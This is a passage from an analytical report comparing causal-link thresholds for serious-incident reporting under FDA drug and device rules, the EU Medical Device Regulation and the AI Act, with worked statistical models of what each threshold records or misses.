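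The third example largely explains why trials can use a stricter test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 older patients take a new drug and 1,000 similar patients take a placebo. If 20 people in the placebo group and 22 in the drug group have heart attacks, there is little reason to blame the drug, and FDA would learn very little from 22 separate reports. If 45 people in the drug group have heart attacks, there is good evidence that the drug causes them, even though no single patient's file looks any different. A trial sponsor can make this comparison because it knows how many people took the drug and what happened to those who didn't.

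Events that don't meet a strict threshold for reporting to FDA also stay in the trial's own data. WCG, a company that provides services for clinical trials, notes that doctors running a trial must immediately tell the sponsor about all serious adverse events, drug related or not, and assess the possible link to the drug. An involvement rule therefore governs doctors' reports to the sponsor, and the stricter test applies only to the sponsor's urgent reports to FDA. A heart attack that the sponsor doesn't urgently report to FDA still counts in the comparison between the trial's two groups.

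After approval there is usually no comparison group, and often nobody knows exactly how many people took the drug. If the company doesn't report an event, the regulator may have no record of it. An FDA exception supports this explanation. For events found in studies of marketed drugs, section 314.80 requires an urgent report only if the company concludes that there is a reasonable possibility the drug caused the event. The threshold therefore depends on how the information was gathered as well as on whether FDA has approved the drug.

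FDA reached the stricter trial test gradually. The 2001 version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *IND safety reports*, required only a reasonable possibility that the drug may have caused the event, and did not define that phrase in terms of evidence. The agency rewrote the rule in FDA's *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010), with the stated aim of receiving "relevant and useful safety information". It then announced final guidance in FDA's *Sponsor Responsibilities* (2025). RQA's *Sponsor responsibilities* (2025), a summary by a professional association for research quality, describes the guidance as an attempt to reduce over-reporting of events that don't reflect a real change in risk, so FDA apparently still thought sponsors were reporting too much 15 years after it rewrote the rule.

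Under the trial rule, as under the AI Act, a slow analysis can postpone the report, because the 15 days run from when the sponsor determines that the information qualifies. FDA limits the delay by requiring sponsors to review safety information promptly and by setting a seven-day deadline for unexpected suspected reactions that are fatal or life-threatening. Those seven days start when the sponsor first receives the information.

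Some AI products could meet the conditions for a trial-style threshold. A company could introduce a scan-reading tool in half of a group of clinics and compare how many tumours each half misses. But once customers use the tool everywhere and nobody tracks outcomes without it, the argument for requiring more evidence no longer applies. Requiring a "reasonable likelihood" of causation for AI systems in ordinary use would apply a test at least as strict as the one for trials, in conditions that look more like those after approval.

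### US device rules and the option of ruling the device out

Software that reads scans is usually a medical device, so device rules are the closer model for AI. The US device rules are in Part 803 of the same federal regulations. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, a manufacturer has 30 calendar days to report after it receives information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" that its device "may have caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. This wording is doubly cautious because the information only has to suggest that the device may have contributed.

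*21 C.F.R. Subpart A—General Provisions* defines "caused or contributed" just as broadly. The definition includes events where the device "was or may have been a factor", and the listed reasons include malfunction, poor design, labelling and user error. A radiologist who trusts an all-clear too readily has arguably made a user error, but the manufacturer still has to report it. This makes sense if the regulator wants to learn about design, because a mistake that many users make may well come from the way the product presents its results. It might take twenty similar reports to show this.

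The manufacturer must also report a malfunction, even if nobody was hurt, when the same device or a similar one would be "likely to cause or contribute to" death or serious injury if the malfunction happened again. "Likely" is a higher threshold than "may have", but it applies to future harm, not to the cause of past harm. A tumour missed by the tool can still be reportable even if a doctor spots it and treats the patient in time. A single miss may not count as a malfunction, though, because Part 803 defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The tool's documented miss rate therefore matters here too.

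Under section 803.20, no report is due if the company or hospital has information that would lead a person qualified to make a medical judgment to reasonably conclude that the device did not cause or contribute to the harm. Doctors, nurses, risk managers and biomedical engineers all qualify. The organisation must keep the information that the person used. A similar exemption in *21 C.F.R. Subpart B—Generally Applicable Requirements for Individual Adverse Event Reports* applies when the original information was wrong and no device-related event occurred. The company must also keep the documentation in that case.

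A company that can't decide whether its product was responsible for a harm has no duty to report under a causal-link rule, but it must report under Part 803 if the information reasonably suggests that the device may have contributed. The duty ends only if a qualified person makes a reasoned decision that the device was not responsible, and an inspector can later ask to see the reasoning. That person may be the manufacturer's own employee, so the reliability of the exemption depends on their judgment and on the inspections.

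Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries that a device has or may have caused or contributed to. They have ten working days to report deaths to both FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries normally to the manufacturer alone. The manufacturer, which knows the product, therefore learns of the harm from the hospital that knows the patient, and neither has to establish the cause first.

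### EU device rules

In the EU, Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation requires a manufacturer to report a serious incident immediately after establishing that a causal relationship with its device exists or is "reasonably possible". It must report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. For a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, the manufacturer must report as soon as it suspects a causal relationship, and within ten days. For a serious public health threat, the limit is two days.

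The Regulation defines an incident as a malfunction or deterioration in a device's characteristics or performance. The definition also covers undesirable side-effects, inadequate information from the manufacturer and use errors due to ergonomic features. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly "led, might have led or might lead" to death, a serious deterioration in health or a serious public health threat. Because this wording covers near misses, a manufacturer can report an incident before anyone is injured.

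Article 87 also requires a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable to submit a report anyway, within the normal deadline.

National authorities and the European Commission explain these terms in MDCG 2023-3, a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group. They treat an incident as reportable if it had or could have had one of the serious outcomes and a causal relationship with the device is established, reasonably possible or suspected. The manufacturer counts as aware of a potential incident as soon as any employee or representative receives information about it, even if its engineers haven't finished their analysis. The guidance also counts indirect harm, the kind most diagnostic AI would cause, where a device's wrong result leads to a delayed diagnosis or the wrong treatment.

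Known error rates can reduce the number of individual reports. Article 87 exempts expected side-effects from individual reporting if the manufacturer has clearly documented and quantified them. They fall under trend reporting instead, which requires the manufacturer to report a significant increase in their frequency or severity. A missed tumour on a scan doesn't fit easily under "side-effect", which normally means something the device does to the body. But the parallel regulation for laboratory tests exempts expected *erroneous results* on the same conditions. Software that misreads blood samples at its documented rate may therefore lead to no individual reports, while software that misreads chest scans at the same rate probably would lead to them.

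### Device wording against the AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act has the same structure as Article 87 of the Medical Device Regulation, including the deadlines of 15, ten and two days, but its wording differs.

| Point | EU device rules | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the link, general rule | Causal relationship "reasonably possible" | "Reasonable likelihood" of a causal link |
| When a suspicion is enough | Deaths and unanticipated serious deterioration in health | Deaths |
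| Connection with harm | The incident led, might have led or might lead to it | The incident "directly or indirectly leads to" it |
| What starts the 15 days | Awareness of the incident | Awareness of the serious incident |
| Doubt about whether to report | Report within the normal deadline | No equivalent rule |
| User error | Counts if due to ergonomic features | Not in the Act; the Commission's draft guidance excludes unexpected errors |

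In ordinary English, something can be reasonably possible without being likely. Suppose the hospital's reviewers think there is a one in five chance that the radiologist would have found the tumour without the tool's all-clear. Most people would say it is reasonably possible that the tool contributed to the delay, but few would say it is likely. The device manufacturer would have to report, while a provider under the AI Act's general rule could plausibly decline. A court could give weight to the difference in wording, because the device wording was available when the drafters wrote the AI Act. They may still have meant the two phrases to be equivalent, since neither law attaches a number to its phrase.

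The starting point for the 15 days matters about as much. Under the device rules, the period starts when a manufacturer becomes aware of an incident, such as a wrong result, even if it has not yet decided whether the incident harmed anyone. Manufacturers must also report when in doubt, which removes most of the remaining room for delay. The AI Act leaves more room for delay because its deadline depends on the disputed meaning of "serious incident".

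US device law covers user error more broadly than EU device law or the Commission's AI draft, because it includes every user error that may have been a factor in the harm. Under EU device law, the test is whether the product's design led to the error. MDCG 2023-3 also separates use errors from abnormal use, which means deliberately using the device in a way the manufacturer did not intend. Under the Commission's AI draft, the test is whether the error was unexpected. If a radiologist overlooks a warning in tiny print, an EU device manufacturer has to consider whether the print was too small. An AI provider can argue about whether it foresaw that someone would overlook the warning, and it holds most of the evidence on that question.

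### What Article 73(10) leaves to the AI Act

For most medical AI, the weaker wording won't affect injury reports, because manufacturers make those under the device rules. Article 73(10) limits their reports under the AI Act to rights infringements, so they don't have to report the same injury twice under slightly different legal tests. It applies to high-risk AI systems that are medical devices or laboratory tests, or safety components of either.

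The division produces an odd result when one fault causes both kinds of harm. Suppose a skin cancer detection app misses far more cancers on dark skin. The manufacturer reports each serious missed cancer to the device authority once it is reasonably possible that the app contributed. The discrimination falls under the AI Act, which has a higher causal threshold and, in the draft, a "large scale" condition. The device authority could therefore have dozens of reports, enough to reveal the bias, before any AI Act report is due. But it might not notice the pattern if the reports leave out skin colour.

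Article 73(10) also means that anyone looking for records of medical AI failures in Europe will mostly have to search device reports. A hospital assistant that staff use only for scheduling or general writing isn't a medical device, so the Article 73(10) exemption doesn't apply to it. But such a tool usually isn't a high-risk system either, so Article 73 usually doesn't cover it.

### One missed tumour under each rule

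The missed-tumour example from the beginning shows how far apart the deadlines can be. Suppose that on 3 March the hospital discovers that a patient's cancer has spread and finds a visible tumour on last year's scan, which the AI tool had marked as clear. On 5 March it tells the integrator, which is the manufacturer under device law, without giving an opinion on the cause. On 10 April the integrator's engineers reproduce the error and conclude that it probably delayed treatment for the patient, who is alive but seriously ill.

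The drug rules don't apply to software, so their dates below are the ones that would apply if the tool were a drug and its labelling did not mention missed tumours.

| Rule | What starts the period | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| US marketed drugs, 314.80 | Company receives the information | 20 March |
| Marketed drugs under E2D | The four minimum facts are present; the hospital's message implies suspicion | 20 March |
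| US drug trials, 312.32 | Sponsor determines that evidence suggests a link | 25 April, or later if it waits for a comparison of groups |
| US devices, Part 803 | Manufacturer receives information suggesting that the device may have contributed | 4 April |
| EU devices, Article 87 | Manufacturer is aware of the incident | 20 March, and sooner once a link is reasonably possible |
| AI Act, Article 73(2), if the tool were not a device | Disputed | 20 March, or no duty before 10 April on the narrow reading |
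| AI Act with Article 73(10) | No duty for the injury | None |

The EU device date applies only if the manufacturer had anticipated missed tumours in its risk analysis, as any maker of such a tool should have. If the deterioration counts as unanticipated, the report is due within ten days, by 15 March.

Suppose the hospital adds that a second radiologist had independently called the same scan clear, so neither reading passes the but-for test. Under the US rule for marketed drugs, nothing changes, because cause is irrelevant. Under E2D, the report is still due unless the hospital says the tool played no part. A US device manufacturer could have a doctor rule the tool out as a cause of this injury, but might still have to report the false all-clear as a malfunction, since the next patient may not have a second reader. In the EU, the device manufacturer would probably also have to report, because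 the error "might lead" to serious harm. Under the Commission's AI draft, which relies on the but-for test, a provider outside the medical sector would not have to report an equivalent case.

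## Calculating what each threshold records and misses

The practical difference between "reasonably possible" in one law and "reasonable likelihood" in another depends on how many harms fall between the two thresholds. That number is hard to observe because unreported harms leave few traces, but a simple model can show how it varies. In this model, reporting is a detection problem, like screening for a disease. A lower causal threshold catches more of the harms that a system caused, but also more events that it had nothing to do with.

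### Sensitivity, false positives and Bayes' rule

*Sensitivity* is the share of harms caused by the AI system that are recorded. The *false-positive rate* is the share of unrelated events that are recorded. The *posterior probability* is the chance that the system caused a particular event, given the evidence about that event. A threshold such as "more likely than not" sets a minimum posterior probability.

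The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated events that a scheme records, and it is easily confused with the share of reports that are wrong. If unrelated events vastly outnumber caused ones, a scheme can record only 3% of the unrelated events and still have mostly wrong reports.

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability, and is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

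The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the system caused the event than if it didn't. Suppose the system causes one event in five, so the odds before any evidence are 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises the odds to 8 to 4, a probability of two in three. In general, if p is the share of events that the system caused and L is the likelihood ratio, the posterior probability is pL / (pL + 1 − p).

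### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. In one year, 10,000 users of an AI system suffer a serious event. The system caused 200 of these events, and the other 9,800 would have happened anyway. The reporter can't tell which events the system caused, but gives each one an evidence score based on the logs, the timing and any notes. Within each group, the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. They average 0 for unrelated events and 1.5 for caused ones, so the two groups overlap a lot.

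The calculation has four steps:

1. Before any evidence, the odds that the system caused an event are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49.
2. For a score x, the ratio of the two bell curves gives a likelihood ratio of exp(1.5x − 1.125). A score of 1.5 gives about 3.1.
3. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds. For a score of 1.5, they are 3.1 to 49, a probability of about 6%.
4. Each threshold corresponds to a minimum score. A probability of 50% needs a likelihood ratio of 49 and therefore a score of 3.34. About 3.3% of caused harms score that high, and 0.04% of unrelated events.

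| Report if the probability is at least | Minimum score | Caused harms recorded, of 200 | Unrelated events recorded, of 9,800 | Caused harms as a share of reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.34 | 6 or 7 | 4 | 62% |
| 10% | 1.88 | 70 | 295 | 19% |
| 5% | 1.38 | 109 | 819 | 12% |
| No causal test | None | 200 | 9,800 | 2% |

At a 50% threshold, the record misses about 97% of the harm, even though the reporter is honest and makes no calculation errors. The average harm caused by the system has a score of 1.5, which means the available evidence gives only a 6% chance that the system caused it. The regulator sees ten or eleven reports, most of them correct, and could easily conclude that the scheme works well and the product is fairly safe.

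Lowering the threshold has diminishing returns. Going from 10% to 5% adds 39 caused harms and 524 unrelated events, so about one in 14 of the extra reports concerns a caused harm. Dropping the causal test adds another 91 caused harms, but they make up only about one in 100 of the extra reports.

The right threshold for a single case depends on how bad it is to miss a harm the AI system caused compared with handling a report of one it didn't cause. If a miss is 9 times as bad, it makes sense to report when the probability of causation is at least 10%, and if it is 19 times as bad, at least 5%. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if a miss is no worse than an unnecessary report, which is very hard to defend for deaths and serious injuries.

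Better evidence changes the results as much as a lower threshold does. If much fuller logs raised the average score of caused harms from 1.5 to 3 and nothing else changed, a 50% threshold would record 116 caused harms and only 25 unrelated events, and a 10% threshold would record 165 caused harms and 191 unrelated events. A law that requires good logs could therefore use a stricter causal test, provided that whoever decides whether to report has access to the logs.

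Real evidence won't follow neat bell curves. But if "reasonably possible" means about 5% or 10%, and "reasonable likelihood" means about 50%, the first wording would record dozens more harms than the second in this example.

### How weak reports add up

So far, the model treats each event separately. A regulator can also look at many events together, and the combined evidence can be overwhelming even when the evidence in each case is weak.

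Suppose that all 200 caused harms are of one type, and that 300 events of this type would have happened anyway. The regulator knows to expect 300 and sees 500. Such counts typically vary by about their square root, here 17, so chance can't plausibly explain an excess of 200, which is more than eleven times the usual variation. Yet without further evidence, the probability that the system caused any one person's harm is 200 in 500, or 40%, so a "more likely than not" rule would produce no reports, as with the 30 missed tumours described earlier.

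The regulator also has to sort the events into sensible types. If it looked only at the overall total, it would see 10,000 events where it expected 9,800. The usual variation in that total is 99, so the same 200 harms would be barely distinguishable from chance.

Weak reports can also add up to strong evidence that a system is *able* to cause some type of harm. Suppose a regulator initially gives this a 1% chance, and each report is 1.5 times as likely if the system can cause the harm as if it can't. One report raises the chance to about 1.5%, which is too low for anyone to act on. With twenty independent reports, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 3,300, and the chance rises to 97%. This calculation requires the reports to be independent. If the twenty reports describe only ten events, each reported by two people, the combined ratio is 58 and the chance is 37%.

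During the COVID-19 pandemic, drug companies received huge numbers of reports with too little detail to assess medically. *Challenges and Innovations in Pharmacovigilance and Signal Management During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes how they relied on pooling these reports and comparing the totals with normal disease rates. For AI, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that regulators and developers should collect individual users' experiences in a similar way, partly because users run into problems that nobody thought to test for. Current AI laws offer little basis for pooling reports because they mostly provide for assessing incidents one at a time.

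### Comparing one product's reports with another's

*Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* explains that drug regulators developed disproportionality analysis because they usually don't know how many people use a product. The method asks whether a particular harm makes up an unusually large share of one product's reports. The simplest version is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Here is an invented example:

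| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI system | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other products | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The harm makes up 3% of the system's reports and 1% of reports about other products, so the PRR is 3.0. A ratio based on few reports could be high by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval, here about 2.0 to 4.5. They often add a chi-squared statistic, here about 31, which measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* uses a typical set of criteria for a signal: a PRR of at least 2, a chi-squared statistic of at least 4, at least three cases, and a confidence interval entirely above 1. The invented system easily meets all four.

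A causal threshold removes reports before anyone can do this calculation, and the damage depends on which reports it removes. If it removes nine in ten at random from every cell of the table, 3 of the system's 100 remaining reports concern the harm, compared with 10 of 1,000 for other products. The PRR is still 3.0, but its confidence interval now runs from about 0.8 to 10.7 and the chi-squared statistic falls to 3.1, so there is no longer a signal. Uniform screening doesn't bias the ratio, but it reduces the statistical power to distinguish the ratio from chance.

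Selective screening is worse because it changes the ratio. Suppose the company thinks its system can't cause this harm and files only 10 of the 30 reports, while filing all 970 of the others. The harm now makes up 10 of 980 reports, and the PRR drops to 1.02, which no longer shows the problem. If the company instead files all 30 but only half of the others, the PRR rises to 5.8.

Some uneven filters barely change the PRR. If reporters for all products file only a third of their reports of this harm, it stays close to 3. A related measure, the reporting odds ratio, doesn't change at all. It multiplies the two cells on one diagonal of the table and divides by the product of the other two, so a filter that removes the same share of a harm's reports for every product cancels out. A filter distorts the ratio when it depends on the combination of product and harm. A causal threshold is such a filter,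 because reporters must judge whether *this* product caused *this* harm. They readily accept well-known links and dismiss ones that nobody has considered, so a strict threshold tends to exaggerate known harms and hide new ones.

The PRR also depends on which products are compared. If every chatbot causes a harm equally often, that harm makes up the same share of each product's reports and every PRR is about 1, however common the harm is. Products that look independent may also run on the same model and share its faults. Comparing AI systems with unrelated software would avoid this, but people may report problems with the two in very different ways.

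Even a sound signal is only a reason to investigate. The number of users is unknown, so the method can't measure the real risk or establish cause, as *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* points out. Often no published investigation follows. *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021* found that the vast majority of signals from such analyses had never been verified, and concluded that nobody knows whether to take them seriously.

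### Testing reports as they arrive

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find harmed groups while reports are still coming in. It compares each group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If young men are 10% of the users but send 40% of the reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of four. The researchers choose a factor in advance, such as two, and test whether any group exceeds it.

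An ordinary statistical test will eventually give a false alarm if someone repeats it after every report. The paper offers two sequential tests that limit the chance of *ever* wrongly flagging any group, to 10% in its experiments. Both also correct for the number of groups, since testing more groups creates more chances for error.

The first test counts the reports from each group. With a factor of two, a group that makes up 10% of users should send at most 20% of the reports, so after 100 reports its limit is 20 plus a safety margin. The margin grows only slightly faster than the square root of the total number of reports. If the group keeps sending more than 20% of the reports, its excess grows in proportion to the total, so its count eventually passes the limit.

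The second works like a series of bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets, before each report, that it will come from the group. With the same 20% limit, a full bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 after a correct guess and by 0.8 after a wrong one. If the group sends 20% of the reports or fewer, the gambler can't expect to gain, so large winnings are evidence that the group sends more. With 29 groups and a 10% error limit, the method raises an alarm when the gambler has 290 units. If the group sends 40% of the reports, full bets would reach that amount in roughly 56 reports. In practice, the method starts with a bet of zero and adjusts the size as reports come in.

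Dai and colleagues tried both tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. By then, research had confirmed that young men faced the highest risk. With a factor of two, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021. The counting test took 69 reports, or 34 in a version whose error limit holds only approximately. The researchers knew in hindsight to look at myocarditis, so their task was easier than the one regulators faced at the time.

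If a causal threshold had removed half the reports at random, the betting test would still have needed about 61 reports after filtering, so about 122 would have had to come in. The 111th report came on 20 April, so the threshold would have delayed the alarm by at least four weeks, into the middle of a mass vaccination campaign.

The method rests on two main assumptions. One is that someone knows each group's share of users. The other is a limit on how much groups differ in their reporting habits. Without that limit, the analyst can't draw conclusions about harm, because a group can be overrepresented simply because its members complain more. For example, if no group's ratio of reports to harms is more than 1.25 times the average, and a group is overrepresented by a factor of 1.75, then it suffers harm at least 1.4 times as often as average (1.75 divided by 1.25).

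Uniform screening doesn't change that guarantee, because it lowers every group's ratio of reports to harms by the same proportion. But if a company passes on one group's reports twice as readily as other groups', the limit might have to rise to 2.5. The same overrepresentation would then guarantee only that the group suffers at least 0.7 times the average harm, which doesn't show that it is harmed more than average. The guarantee also covers only flagged groups, and a badly harmed group that rarely complains may never be flagged.

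The researchers also simulated complaints about mortgage refusals, using real 2019 applications to three of the largest US lenders. They looked for groups in which the lenders often refused people with healthy finances. When those people were the most likely to complain, the betting test needed an average of 638 reports to flag a group as overrepresented by a factor of 1.2. When the applicants with the *weakest* finances complained most, it needed only 403, and the first groups it flagged were still about 1.65 times as likely as average to suffer unjustified refusals. Large numbers of unfounded complaints therefore didn't make the test useless. Requiring overrepresentation by a factor of 1.8 raised the number of reports needed in the first case from 638 to over 16,000.

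Groups can be defined by features of the product as well as by demographics. Dai and colleagues suggest testing batches of a drug, and the equivalent for AI would be software versions or settings. A regulator could ask whether the latest version of a scan reader accounts for a larger share of missed tumours than of scans. The integrator could easily supply the version's share of scans, and no single report would have to establish why the tool failed.

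### Comparing reports with the normal rate

Observed-versus-expected analysis tests whether a harm happens more often among users than it would without the product. The expected number is the number of people exposed, multiplied by the normal rate of the event and by the length of the risk window, the period when the product could plausibly cause it. *The Expected Number of Background Disease Events during Mass Immunization in China* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2013) calculates that if 10 million people receive a vaccine, 7.71 of them will develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder, within six weeks by coincidence. Eight reports in that period would therefore be unremarkable because they are close to the expected number, but thirty would be alarming.

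This method works much less well than the PRR under a causal threshold. Suppose a vaccine doubles the number of cases from about 8 to 16, and doctors report only the half that they consider suspicious. The regulator sees 8 reports, expects 8 cases, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Even uniform screening lowers the ratio of reports to expected cases, because the normal rate includes every case, whatever its cause. Analysts can fairly compare reports with the normal rate only under an involvement rule with good compliance.

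During the pandemic, the European Medicines Agency required vaccine manufacturers to use the method to look for new safety problems, and they did so on a very large scale. Serradell, Fretta and colleagues (2025), in *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, report that it identified no new safety concerns. They work for manufacturers, which have an interest in less demanding rules, but they describe specific difficulties. Companies counted cases without checking the diagnosis, many reports lacked the patient's age or the date of onset, and the normal rates varied widely between sources. In one case, a regulator asked a company to include sepsis in its search for a rare inflammatory condition. Sepsis is at least 150 times as common, which made the result impossible to interpret. The method worked better for following up suspicions raised elsewhere.

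An independent accuracy check points to the same trade-off as the detection model. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested the approach on events that vaccines don't cause and on artificial signals that the researchers added to the data. Most analyses overestimated risks. They raised false alarms for 20% to 100% of the unrelated events but missed at most 20% of the artificial signals. A statistical correction reduced false alarms to the intended level, but the analyses then missed more signals.

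Users can also differ from the general population in ways that hide harm. *COVID-19 vaccination and short-term mortality risk* cites a study of over three million adults in Singapore, in which deaths were 0.44 times as frequent in the month after a booster dose as in other periods. This is probably partly because people close to death don't usually get vaccinated. A product could therefore kill some of its users while their overall death rate stayed below normal.

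### Deaths by coincidence among ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the company's total as 1.2 billion weekly users, and Rocha (2026), in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*, attributes the same figure for ChatGPT to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Every day, some of the people who used ChatGPT within the past week die for reasons that have nothing to do with a chatbot.

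OpenAI doesn't give a death rate for its users, so the estimate needs an assumption. Suppose that 2 in 1,000 die each year. This is well below the rate for the world's population, because users are probably younger and people who are dying often stop using a chatbot. The expected number is:

1.2 billion × 0.002 × 7/365 ≈ 46,000 deaths a week

At 1 death per 1,000 users a year, the figure would be 23,000 a week, and at 4 per 1,000 it would be 92,000. Under the middle assumption, an involvement rule that covered every death within a week of use would require about 2.4 million reports a year about a single product. Nearly all would concern heart disease, cancer, accidents and other causes that a conversation rarely affects. OpenAI wouldn't hear of most of these deaths.

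An involvement rule therefore works for a scan reader, which a hospital uses for a specific task on a specific patient, but the rule needs a narrower definition of involvement for a general-purpose chatbot. Lawmakers could limit the rule to certain kinds of death, or to cases where the user had discussed the danger with the chatbot.

Restricting the count to suicides lowers it a lot but still leaves a large number. If users die by suicide at an assumed rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, about 2,300 suicides a week would occur by coincidence within seven days after a conversation. Chance would move that count by about 48 in a typical week, so 100 extra deaths in a week would in principle stand out. But a 5% error in the assumed rate would change the expected count by 115, which is more than those 100 extra deaths. With this many users, uncertainty about the normal rate matters more than chance,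 and collecting more reports doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure in its estimates. If the share hasn't changed, that is 1.8 million people a week. Their suicide rate would be far above average even if the chatbot had no effect, so the general population is the wrong comparison. A fairer one would be similar people who turned to something else, or users of an earlier version with different safeguards. Without such a comparison, the number of deaths among them can't show whether the chatbot made things worse, made no difference or helped.

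### What skews the counts

Mengesha and colleagues found that most AI harms have no public data on how many people or decisions are exposed, although user numbers are public for a few famous products. A raw count of incidents therefore cannot separate how often a system does harm from how many people use it and how readily people report. They estimate that US conversations in which users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged these thoughts or failed to discourage them rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but their share fell from 60% to 33%.

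Those estimates rest largely on OpenAI's figures, which the researchers extended to all other chatbots. When they allowed for uncertainty, their model gave a 59% chance that conversations were becoming safer while use grew, and a 10% chance that both risk and exposure were rising. In the remaining cases, the direction was unclear.

News coverage can increase reports without any increase in harm. It can also hide a problem with one product by increasing reports about others. In the PRR example, suppose a scandal prompts 400 extra reports of the same harm about competing products. The harm's share of reports about those products rises from 1% to 4.8%, and the system's PRR falls from 3.0 to 0.6 with no change in the system itself. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* lists other influences on reporting, including court cases and regulators' own actions.

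Duplicates are a particular problem for AI, because many records come from the news. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's database of AI incidents and found 77 matches for chatbots and self-harm in 2025. After they removed repeated stories and general articles on the topic, three individual cases remained. By contrast, 12 matches in a different database for the same year represented between 10,000 and 110,000 harms, because single entries described whole populations of users.

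A company that decides what to report can also report fewer harms without misjudging the evidence in any single case. In the detection example, the system caused 2% of the serious events. If the company assumes 1%, which it could easily justify for a new product, and otherwise applies a 10% threshold correctly, it records 40 of the harms the system caused instead of 70. An inspector who checked individual files would find no mistake, because the bias lies in an assumption applied to all of them. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting the starting assumption themselves, or by requiring companies to report the facts and letting someone else estimate the probability.

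The main practical argument for a causal threshold is the time it takes to read reports. If each report in the detection example took two hours, a regulator would need 730 hours for the 365 reports at the 10% threshold. With no causal test, it would need 20,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time staff. Software may reduce this time. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to sort incident records, and on two test questions its decisions fell within the range of disagreement between human assessors, though two questions are too few to show that it is as accurate as they are. Faster sorting would weaken the case for asking companies to screen out doubtful reports, but it couldn't supply facts that a reporter left out.

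## Tests of causal judgement in single cases and surveys of reporters

The hypothetical reporter in the previous section gave every case the right probability. Under a causal-link rule, real people have to come close to that, usually working from one file with no comparison group. Since the 1970s, drug safety researchers have tested whether people can do this by having several assessors rate the same cases. Agreement is often poor and tends to be weakest in the middle of the scale, where the legal thresholds are.

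### Two ways to judge a case

Two methods are in frequent use, according to Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*. One is the WHO-UMC system, named after the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden. The assessor weighs everything in the file and chooses one of six categories, with guidelines that are loose on purpose. In outline:

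- **Certain:** the timing fits, nothing else explains the event, and it went away when the patient stopped the drug and, where anyone tried this, came back when the patient took it again.
- **Probable or likely:** the timing fits, other explanations are unlikely, and the patient improved after stopping.
- **Possible:** the timing fits, but an illness or another drug could also explain the event.
- **Unlikely:** the timing makes a link improbable, and something else explains the event well.
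- **Conditional:** the assessor is waiting for more information.
- **Unassessable:** the information is too thin or contradictory, and nobody can add to it.

Doctors call stopping the drug *dechallenge* and giving it again *rechallenge*. If a rash fades within days of the last pill and returns when the patient takes another, coincidence is unlikely. But few doctors will repeat a drug that they suspect of serious harm. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, searched the FDA's reports for 2024 and found a positive rechallenge, in which the reaction returned, in 6,228 of about 1.48 million cases, or 0.4%. They require a positive rechallenge for a rating of "certain", and on that reading almost no report could receive it.

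The other method is a questionnaire that Naranjo and colleagues (1981) published in *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions*. The assessor answers its ten questions with yes, no or unknown. Each answer carries points, and the total ranges from −4 to 13. A total of 9 or more means "definite", 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and 0 or less "doubtful".

Neither method was designed for legal thresholds, but a suspicion rule corresponds roughly to a threshold of "possible", and a causal-link rule roughly to one of "probable".

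### How often assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, because two people who guess will sometimes agree by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If two assessors agree on 71% of cases and would have agreed on 25% by chance, kappa is (71 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

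Naranjo's group first had two physicians and four pharmacists rate 63 suspected reactions without the questionnaire. Kappa between pairs of raters ranged from 0.21 to 0.40. Agreement improved when the same people used the questionnaire, and this is largely why it became widely used.

Senior experts also disagree about causation in single cases. Arimone, Miremont‐Salamé and colleagues (2007), in *Inter‐expert agreement of seven criteria in causality assessment of adverse drug reactions*, asked five senior experts for the probability that a drug had caused an event in each of 31 cases. The researchers grouped the answers into seven bands from "ruled out" to "certain", and kappa was 0.05. The experts also judged seven criteria. They agreed well (0.64) on only one, which covered hard findings such as a toxic blood level of the drug or a validated test. Kappa was 0.09 for whether the patient had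 other risk factors.

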